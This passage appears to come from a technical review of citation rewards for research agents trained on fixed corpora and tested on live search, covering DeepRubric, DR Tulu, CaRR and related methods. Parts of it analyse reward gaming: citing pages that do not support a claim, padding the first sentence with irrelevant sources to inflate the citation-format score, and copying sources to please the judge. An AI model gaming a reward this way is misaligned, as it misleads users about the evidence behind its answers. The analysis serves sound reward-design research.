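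Neither team compared an agent trained only in the local environment with one that finished its training on the live web. Their experience supports using local search to find bugs and compare methods, but it doesn't show how much live training an agent needs at the end.

A developer of a citation reward could work in the same way, using a fixed corpus to test the judge, the scoring rule and the weights repeatedly before the expensive final run. Only the local part would be fully repeatable, but capturing the text from the live part would preserve its citation scores.

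### How a correct answer can hide a weak citation

Each of these agents earned its reward for a correct answer, sometimes with small additions for format or tool use. Suppose three rollouts all answer that the bridge from the first section opened in 1931:

| Rollout | Where the agent got the date | Page it cites | Answer correct? | Citation supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The local history page | The local history page | Yes | Yes |
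| B | The local history page | The council's notice about lorries | Yes | No |
| C | Its memory | The council's notice about lorries | Yes | No |

A reward for correct answers gives all three the same score, so GRPO does nothing to discourage B or C. An accuracy test on the live web wouldn't reveal the problem either.

Memory also makes accuracy less sensitive to a change of search engine. Suppose an agent knows half the answers already and gets the others right only when it finds the evidence. If it finds the evidence for 80% of questions on a local corpus, its accuracy is

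0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

If the agent finds evidence for only 60% of the questions on the live web, accuracy falls to 0.80. But remembered answers also need a source, so the share of questions for which the agent could give a supported answer falls from 80% to 60%, twice the drop in accuracy.

How often agents answer from memory depends on the questions. Chu, Wang and colleagues ran several agents with and without tools, and some strong ones still answered a fair number of difficult questions without any. But on BrowseComp-Plus, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that the agent had opened at least one evidence page in 95% of the attempts that reached the right answer. Memory is probably a minor factor on such obscure questions, but opening the right page doesn't guarantee that the agent cites it. GPT-OSS-120B reached 43.9% accuracy when it could see only search results and couldn't open any pages.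 An agent restricted in this way would have to cite pages it had never read in full.

A local corpus can also make a crude citation habit look good, such as citing the first page opened for every claim. A Wikipedia article on the bridge might give its opening date, the ferry it replaced and the ban on lorries, so an agent with this habit would have all three claims supported. On the live web, the same habit leaves the ban on lorries unsupported, because the local history page covers only the first two claims. This concentration of facts is common in Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues found that 35% of the too-easy questions they analysed were easy because one document contained several of the required facts.

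Citation quality could also hold up better than accuracy in the move from local to live search, because an agent can respond to poor search results by claiming less. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger. *DEEPRUBRIC* tests this directly by training with a citation reward on fixed corpora and measuring citations on live search.

### What live pages add

Preparing a local corpus removes many of the difficulties an agent faces on the web. *ProMMSearchAgent* deleted redirects, disambiguation pages, formatting code and duplicate passages from its Wikipedia corpus, and put the article title and section heading at the start of each passage. A passage might then begin "Old Bridge – History", while a live snippet might say only that "it opened in 1931", without naming the bridge.

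Researchers have measured how common some of these difficulties are, but not how they affect the citations of an agent trained without them.

| Difficulty on the live web | Possible effect on citations | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Paywalls and robot checks | The agent cites an easily opened page instead of a better source | How often they block access, but not how they change an agent's choice of source |
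| Duplicate pages | The agent cites a copy instead of the original, or treats two copies as independent evidence | No effect measured in the experiments here |
| Pages without dates | The agent cites an old rule as if it still applied | No effect measured in the experiments here |
| Conflicting pages | The agent cites whichever page agrees with its answer | The effect of false documents on answers, in *DeepStress*, but with only one document per search |
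| Extraction errors | The agent or the judge misses the supporting passage | How often extraction fails, and the effect of a different page reader on DR Tulu's answers |

A web crawl such as FineWeb keeps some of these difficulties, since its pages can be undated or contradict each other, but it can't reproduce a paywall that appears when the agent tries to open a page. Wikipedia also contains contradictions, but its articles share a layout, and editors usually try to resolve disagreements between them.

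A developer could measure several of these effects by adding them to a fixed corpus one at a time. For example, they could remove the dates from half the pages, or make a tenth of them impossible to open, while keeping the questions and the retriever the same. Any clear change in citation precision or recall would then be due to the pages. That is hard to establish on the live web, where all these conditions vary together.

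## DeepRubric: a citation reward trained on fixed corpora and tested on live search

The experiments in the previous section moved agents from local corpora to live search but scored only their answers. *DEEPRUBRIC* also scores citations. Its eight-billion-parameter agent, DeepRubric-8B, was trained with a citation reward on two fixed corpora: a December 2018 Wikipedia dump and OpenScholar, a searchable collection of scientific papers. It was then tested with Google, Google Scholar and live web pages.

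On SQAv2, the test of cited answers to 100 scientific questions, citation precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 during reinforcement learning, and citation recall rose from 61.4 to 72.2. The agent used no live search in this stage of training, so it must have learned something from the fixed corpora that also works on live results.

### Questions that the corpus can answer

Training questions often come from outside the corpus, which may then lack the evidence, as Zhao and colleagues found for the 2018 Wikipedia dump. DeepRubric's developers avoided this problem by writing the questions from the documents:

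1. The software picks a topic from the corpus, turns it into a broad question and retrieves documents about it.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, proposes narrower questions. The software retrieves documents for each, and the model keeps only the questions that those documents help to answer.
3. The model splits the new questions in the same way, up to three levels down. The result is a tree with about 54 questions on average, 39 of them at the ends of branches.
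4. The model chooses about five of these end questions, merges them into one research question, and writes about seven scoring criteria based on their evidence.
5. GPT-5.1 checks the research question and criteria against the evidence, then keeps, repairs or drops them.

Suppose the corpus contains the local history page and the council notice about the bridge from the first section. Two branches might end in "What did the bridge replace?" and "Which vehicles may use it?" The merged question could be how the bridge's role in local transport has changed. One criterion might require the report to state that the bridge replaced a ferry, and another to explain how the lorry ban affected traffic. About 58% of the criteria require facts, and the rest require comparison or reasoning.

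Drawing the scoring criteria from the corpus helps prevent conflicts with the citation reward. If a criterion required the number of passengers a ferry carried and no document gave it, the agent could meet the criterion only from memory, and the citation reward would penalise the claim for lacking support. When the criteria come from the corpus, the agent can use the same passage to meet a criterion and earn the citation reward.

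The match is still imperfect. GPT-5.1 revised 91.5% of the 9,838 generated examples and dropped another 7.9%. The most common reason for revision was a mismatch between the question and its criteria, and weak evidence was the main reason in 18% of cases. The question-writing model is also instructed to write questions that the chosen evidence alone can't fully answer, so the agent must search for more. The Wikipedia criteria date from 2018, which causes no trouble while the agent searches the same dump, but a correct, up-to-date answer from the live web could lose points.

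To test the criteria directly, the developers took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with false ones, and checked whether the original scored higher than the altered version. It did in about 94% of cases with the tree-based criteria and about 87% with criteria that a model wrote from the question and a single search. This comparison probably favours the tree-based criteria, because the reports were written by DeepRubric-8B, which had been trained to include the facts that those criteria ask for.

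### The reward and its citation-format term

The total reward for a report is

reward = 0.5 × criteria + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

The format part checks that the output has the required structure and at least one citation. The search part rises with the number of tool calls, up to six.

The citation part takes 60% of its value from the same ratings of support and relevance as DR Tulu's, again based on captured text. The other 40% differs. DR Tulu uses the share of cited identifiers that exist, while DeepRubric uses

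format term = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

- v is the share of cited identifiers that exist.
- m is the share of cited claims with at least four words and 18 characters.
- d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report, from 0 to 1.
- n is the number of different real sources cited, divided by six and capped at 1.

The three-sentence answer about the bridge cites two real sources and has an average support score of 0.89. If d is 0.5, the format term is 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.82. The citation reward is then 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.86, compared with 0.93 under DR Tulu's formula.

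An agent could raise this score by adding four more real sources to the first sentence, even if none helped. As in DR Tulu's formula, these extra sources wouldn't lower the support score. If d stayed the same, the format term would rise to 0.95 and the citation reward to 0.91. This loophole matters little for long reports, which usually cite more than six sources.

The judge's instructions may have a larger effect. They let the judge rate a claim as fully supported when the source supports most of its information, so a small unsupported detail can pass. They also describe full support as a case where "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical", which could encourage the agent to copy its sources.

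### Moving from local to live tools

The developers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 200 example rollouts by GPT-5.1. They then ran 140 steps of GRPO, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, which is about one pass through the training set. For the tests, they replaced what lay behind each of the agent's three tools:

| Tool | In reinforcement learning | In testing |
|---|---|---|
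| Web search | Wikipedia passages from December 2018 | Google, through Serper |
| Page reader | Stored Wikipedia articles | Live pages, through Jina Reader |
| Paper search | OpenScholar | Google Scholar, through Serper |

The commands and the system prompt stayed the same, so the agent didn't have to learn new tools. But the documents and rankings were new, and the text was formatted differently.

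| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall SQAv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| DeepRubric after fine-tuning | 83.9 | 61.4 | 79.5 |
| DeepRubric, step 75 | 89.3 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| DeepRubric, step 140 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 86.0 |
| DR Tulu, step 1,900 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| DR Tulu, step 4,000 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 88.3 |

The overall score is the average of citation precision, citation recall, coverage of the test's own criteria, and the share of the answer that is relevant. Better citations account for 4.6 of the 6.5 points DeepRubric gained in reinforcement learning. Nearly all the improvement in citation recall came in the first 75 steps.

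Fine-tuning seems to have improved precision even more. After fine-tuning on only 200 examples, DeepRubric scored 30 points higher than Qwen3-8B with search. But the untrained model's scores match those Shao and colleagues published for it with DR Tulu's tools and instructions, so part of the difference may come from the test setup.

The gains are probably too large to be chance. The developers don't report how much scores vary between questions, but suppose the standard deviation is 20 points. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the difference between two averages over 100 questions has a standard error of

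√(20²/100 + 20²/100) ≈ 2.8 points

The gain in precision is then 2.7 standard errors and the gain in recall 3.8. These standard errors account for chance in the choice of questions, but not for variation between training runs with the same settings.

The citation reward's own contribution is harder to isolate because every version of DeepRubric had it. One comparison suggests that the reward needed good criteria to work well. The developers trained a version for 75 steps with the same questions, local tools and reward weights, but with criteria that a model wrote from a single search. That version scored 80.6 overall on SQAv2, only about one point higher than after fine-tuning.

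In the standard version, better citations alone had added four points to the overall score by step 75. If citations had improved as much with the weaker criteria, the other two parts of the score would have had to fall by about 12 points combined to leave the total at 80.6. Citations more likely improved less, but this is only an inference from the totals, because the developers don't report citation scores for the version with the weaker criteria.

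### What SQAv2 checks

SQAv2 requires full support for recall but only partial support for precision. It would score the three sentences about the bridge as follows:

| Claim | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A and B | 1 | 1/2 |
| It replaced a ferry that carried 200 people a day. | A | 0 | 1 |
| Lorries may not use it. | B | 1 | 1 |

Recall is 67% and precision is 83%. The ferry sentence shows how an agent's precision can be much higher than its recall, because its source is relevant but doesn't support the passenger figure. DeepRubric's final scores have the same pattern, with most citations supporting at least part of their claim but 28% of claims lacking full support.

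As with DR Tulu, DeepRubric's test judge was a different model from its training judge, which was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The improvement is therefore unlikely to reflect only the training judge's biases.

The SQAv2 judge reads the evidence text submitted with the answer and doesn't open the cited page. Citations with only a title get half credit. This rule should rarely affect DeepRubric, because its citations point to text that its tools returned, but it could help an agent that names plausible papers without supplying their text.

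DeepRubric's test searches were live, but the scorer checked the agent's citations against captured text, as in training. The results show that the agent learned to match its claims to the text it receives, and that this skill carries over to text from live search. They don't measure how often a reader who clicks the links would find the same support.

The SQAv2 citation scores are also probably weak evidence about the move from a tidy copy of Wikipedia to shops, news sites and council notices. DR Tulu's agent mostly used its paper search on these questions. If DeepRubric's agent did the same, the scores mainly reflect a move from OpenScholar to Google Scholar, which both contain scientific papers. DeepResearchBench has more general questions, and DeepRubric's score on it rose from 38.0 to 43.6 during reinforcement learning, but that score doesn't cover citations.

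### How it compares with DR Tulu

DR Tulu is the closest available comparison because it started from the same base model and was trained with a similar reward on live search. DeepRubric's precision was 2.9 points higher than the 1,900-step DR Tulu checkpoint's, and its recall was 1.5 points lower. Under the assumption above, either difference could easily be due to chance.

DR Tulu's final checkpoint, at 4,000 steps, has a higher overall score than DeepRubric, 88.3 to 86.0. Its citation scores are slightly lower, so its lead comes entirely from the content of its answers. The earlier 1,000-step checkpoint had better recall than either, at 76.1. These scores give no sign that an agent trained on fixed corpora cites worse than one trained on live search, but other differences between the agents could be hiding a moderate disadvantage.

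One such difference is the search tool used in the test. *DEEPRUBRIC* describes its live tools as the same as DR Tulu's, but it lists Google Scholar for papers, while Shao and colleagues used Semantic Scholar. Semantic Scholar returns full paragraphs, whereas Google Scholar usually shows only a few lines. A short extract is less likely to support a whole claim, which might have lowered DeepRubric's recall.

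The average scores for DeepRubric and DR Tulu are also not directly comparable, because they cover different tests. DeepRubric's average of 68.3 covers SQAv2, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench. DR Tulu's published average of 65.6 also includes HealthBench, on which its fine-tuned and final models both scored much lower than on SQAv2. On the three shared tests, DR Tulu's final checkpoint averages 69.8. Some comparisons with commercial agents also use different samples. OpenAI's ResearchQA score comes from 100 questions and DeepRubric's from 200.

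The developers also asked people to compare the two agents' reports on 30 questions. They removed the agents' names and varied which report came first. Three people with research experience judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

| Judged on | DeepRubric better | Tie | DR Tulu better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and support | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Citation quality | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Overall | 12 | 10 | 8 |

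If the two agents cited equally well, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur about half the time. For accuracy and support, the chance is about 13%. The results are a useful check that the automatic scores aren't badly misleading, and the developers treat them only as an indication of direction.

### Where the saving in GPU time comes from

DeepRubric's reinforcement learning took about 750 GPU-hours, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu's first 1,900 steps. That is a 13-fold difference, but local search explains only part of it. The developers separate the number of rollouts from the cost of each one:

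| | DeepRubric | DR Tulu, step 1,900 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 71,680 | 486,400 | 6.8 |
| GPU-seconds per rollout | 38 | 72 | 1.9 |
| Total GPU-hours | 750 | 9,700 | 12.9 |

Most of the saving comes from running fewer rollouts. Local search could also have reduced the time per rollout, since the agent didn't have to wait for outside services, but DeepRubric ran on Nvidia A100s and DR Tulu on the newer and faster H100s. On the same hardware, DeepRubric's advantage per rollout might have been larger.

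The developers credit the smaller number of rollouts to how they built questions and criteria. The comparisons between types of criteria support this, because better criteria produced higher scores after the same 75 steps. But DeepRubric also had less left to learn about citations, since its precision after fine-tuning was already 83.9, compared with 65.3 for DR Tulu. The two teams also used different judges and batch sizes. The fixed corpora may have helped too, by giving the same results for repeated queries, but the developers did not measure this effect separately.

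The comparison also uses DR Tulu's 1,900-step checkpoint rather than its final 4,000-step model, which took 27,000 GPU-hours and averages 1.5 points more than DeepRubric on the three shared tests. Doubling the number of training questions to about 18,000 and training for 280 steps raised DeepRubric's average to 69.4, 0.4 points below DR Tulu's final model. At the same GPU time per rollout, this longer run would have taken about 1,500 GPU-hours.

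Search fees again played a small part. At DR Tulu's prices, six live searches per rollout would have added about $320 to a total budget of around $1,700.

Longer training on the original 9,000 questions did not help. By step 285, the SQAv2 score had fallen from 86.0 to 84.5, while scores on the other two tests had risen slightly. Of the three, only SQAv2 scores citations, so citation quality may have slipped as the agent saw the same questions again. The fall is small enough to be due to chance, and the score recovered with the larger set of questions. Still, a developer who trains for several passes on a fixed corpus should track citation scores separately from the average.

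### The missing comparison

DeepRubric can't isolate the effect of training on fixed sources because it has no second copy of the agent trained on live search with the same questions and reward. DR Tulu can't serve as that comparison because the two agents differ in questions, criteria, judges, fine-tuning data and length of training. DeepRubric also reports no citation scores with the local tools, so we can't tell how much citation quality changed when the agent moved to live search.

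The live copy would be hard to train fairly. If a criterion expects a population figure from the 2018 Wikipedia dump and the agent finds a newer one, the reward would penalise the agent for being up to date. The developers would have to choose questions with stable answers or update the criteria. Criteria built from scientific papers should need fewer updates, because published papers rarely change.

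### Three other agents with citation rewards

Other researchers have trained agents with rewards for citations, but none of the three below changes from fixed to live sources.

| Agent | Search in training | Search in testing | What the citation reward checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRR | Live Google search and web pages | The same | Whether cited text supports each fact needed for the answer |
| AWA-RL | Wikipedia from 2018 | The same | Whether the citations cover a list of known evidence |
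| AttriCite | Live Semantic Scholar | The same | Whether the agent found the paper that the author cited |

Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared results with and without their citation reward, CaRR, a comparison that DeepRubric lacks. CaRR breaks a difficult question into about ten facts. For each one, a judge checks whether the agent has named the people, places or things involved, whether the cited pages support it, and whether the fact connects to the final answer. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3, depending on the share of facts that pass.

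The researchers examined the citations of their 30-billion-parameter agent on a set of BrowseComp questions. After fine-tuning, its cited pages supported 6.2 out of 10.1 facts on average. This fell to 5.3 after reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers alone, but rose to 6.6 with CaRR. The answer-only reward still raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.2% to 16.0% with the context length used in training, so an agent can get better at answering while its citations get worse.

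That finding makes it harder to infer citation quality from the accuracy results in the previous section. However, the researchers measured support with the same kind of checklist that CaRR rewards, which favours the agent trained with CaRR. The judge seems reliable, because its decisions about support matched a human reviewer's in 95.1% of 164 cases.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents AWA-RL, the method behind the abstention-aware agent, which can reply "not enough information" instead of guessing. Its citation reward gives credit for covering the known evidence and subtracts some for redundant or irrelevant citations. The final calculation gives coverage a weight of 3 and the answer a weight of 2, an unusually large share for citations.

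The researchers trained and tested the agent on the same 2018 Wikipedia corpus and reported no citation scores. Their "precision" is the share of attempted answers that are correct. It rose from 55.9% to 66.2% with the abstention reward, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

The method raises a separate question about transfer, because the reward for declining depends on how often an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly. If p is that success rate, the best setting gives a basic reward of

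1 − p^0.2

Declining a question earns a reward of 0.13 if its success rate is 50% and 0.45 if the rate is 5%, before an adjustment for how often the agent declines overall. A low success rate may mean the corpus lacks the evidence, so an agent trained this way might decline similar questions on the live web even when the evidence is easy to find.

One of the published examples also shows that a well-cited answer can repeat a confusion in the corpus. The question asks what happened to the Curonians in the region where the racing mechanic Erich Zakowski was born. The agent answers that the Soviet Union expelled them, and cites a Wikipedia passage that says so. Another passage in its search results says that the Kursenieki, the people who were expelled, "are often confused with the extinct Curonian Baltic tribe". Both the agent and the reference answer treat the two groups as one, so checking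 the agent's answer against the reference or the cited passage would not reveal the mistake.

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter agent for a narrower task. The agent reads a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed and searches Semantic Scholar for the missing source. The reward is 1 if it picks the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. After training on 350 passages, the agent found the right paper for 59.8% of 299 test passages, up from 49.4%.

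Most of the gain came from better searching. After training, the right paper appeared in the agent's search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the agent chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. The test passages came from papers published a year later than the training passages. The agent improved by a similar amount on biomedical papers, although it had trained only on computer science.

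These results show that the skill carries over to newer papers and another field, but the agent used the same live index throughout. The reward doesn't check whether a paper supports the passage. It gives full credit for any paper the author cited, even a poor one, and none for an equally good alternative. But the scorer needs neither a judge nor the paper's text, so a page that changes or disappears can't affect the score. Changes in Semantic Scholar's index can still affect which papers the agent finds, so Choi and colleagues recorded the date of each search and the papers it returned.
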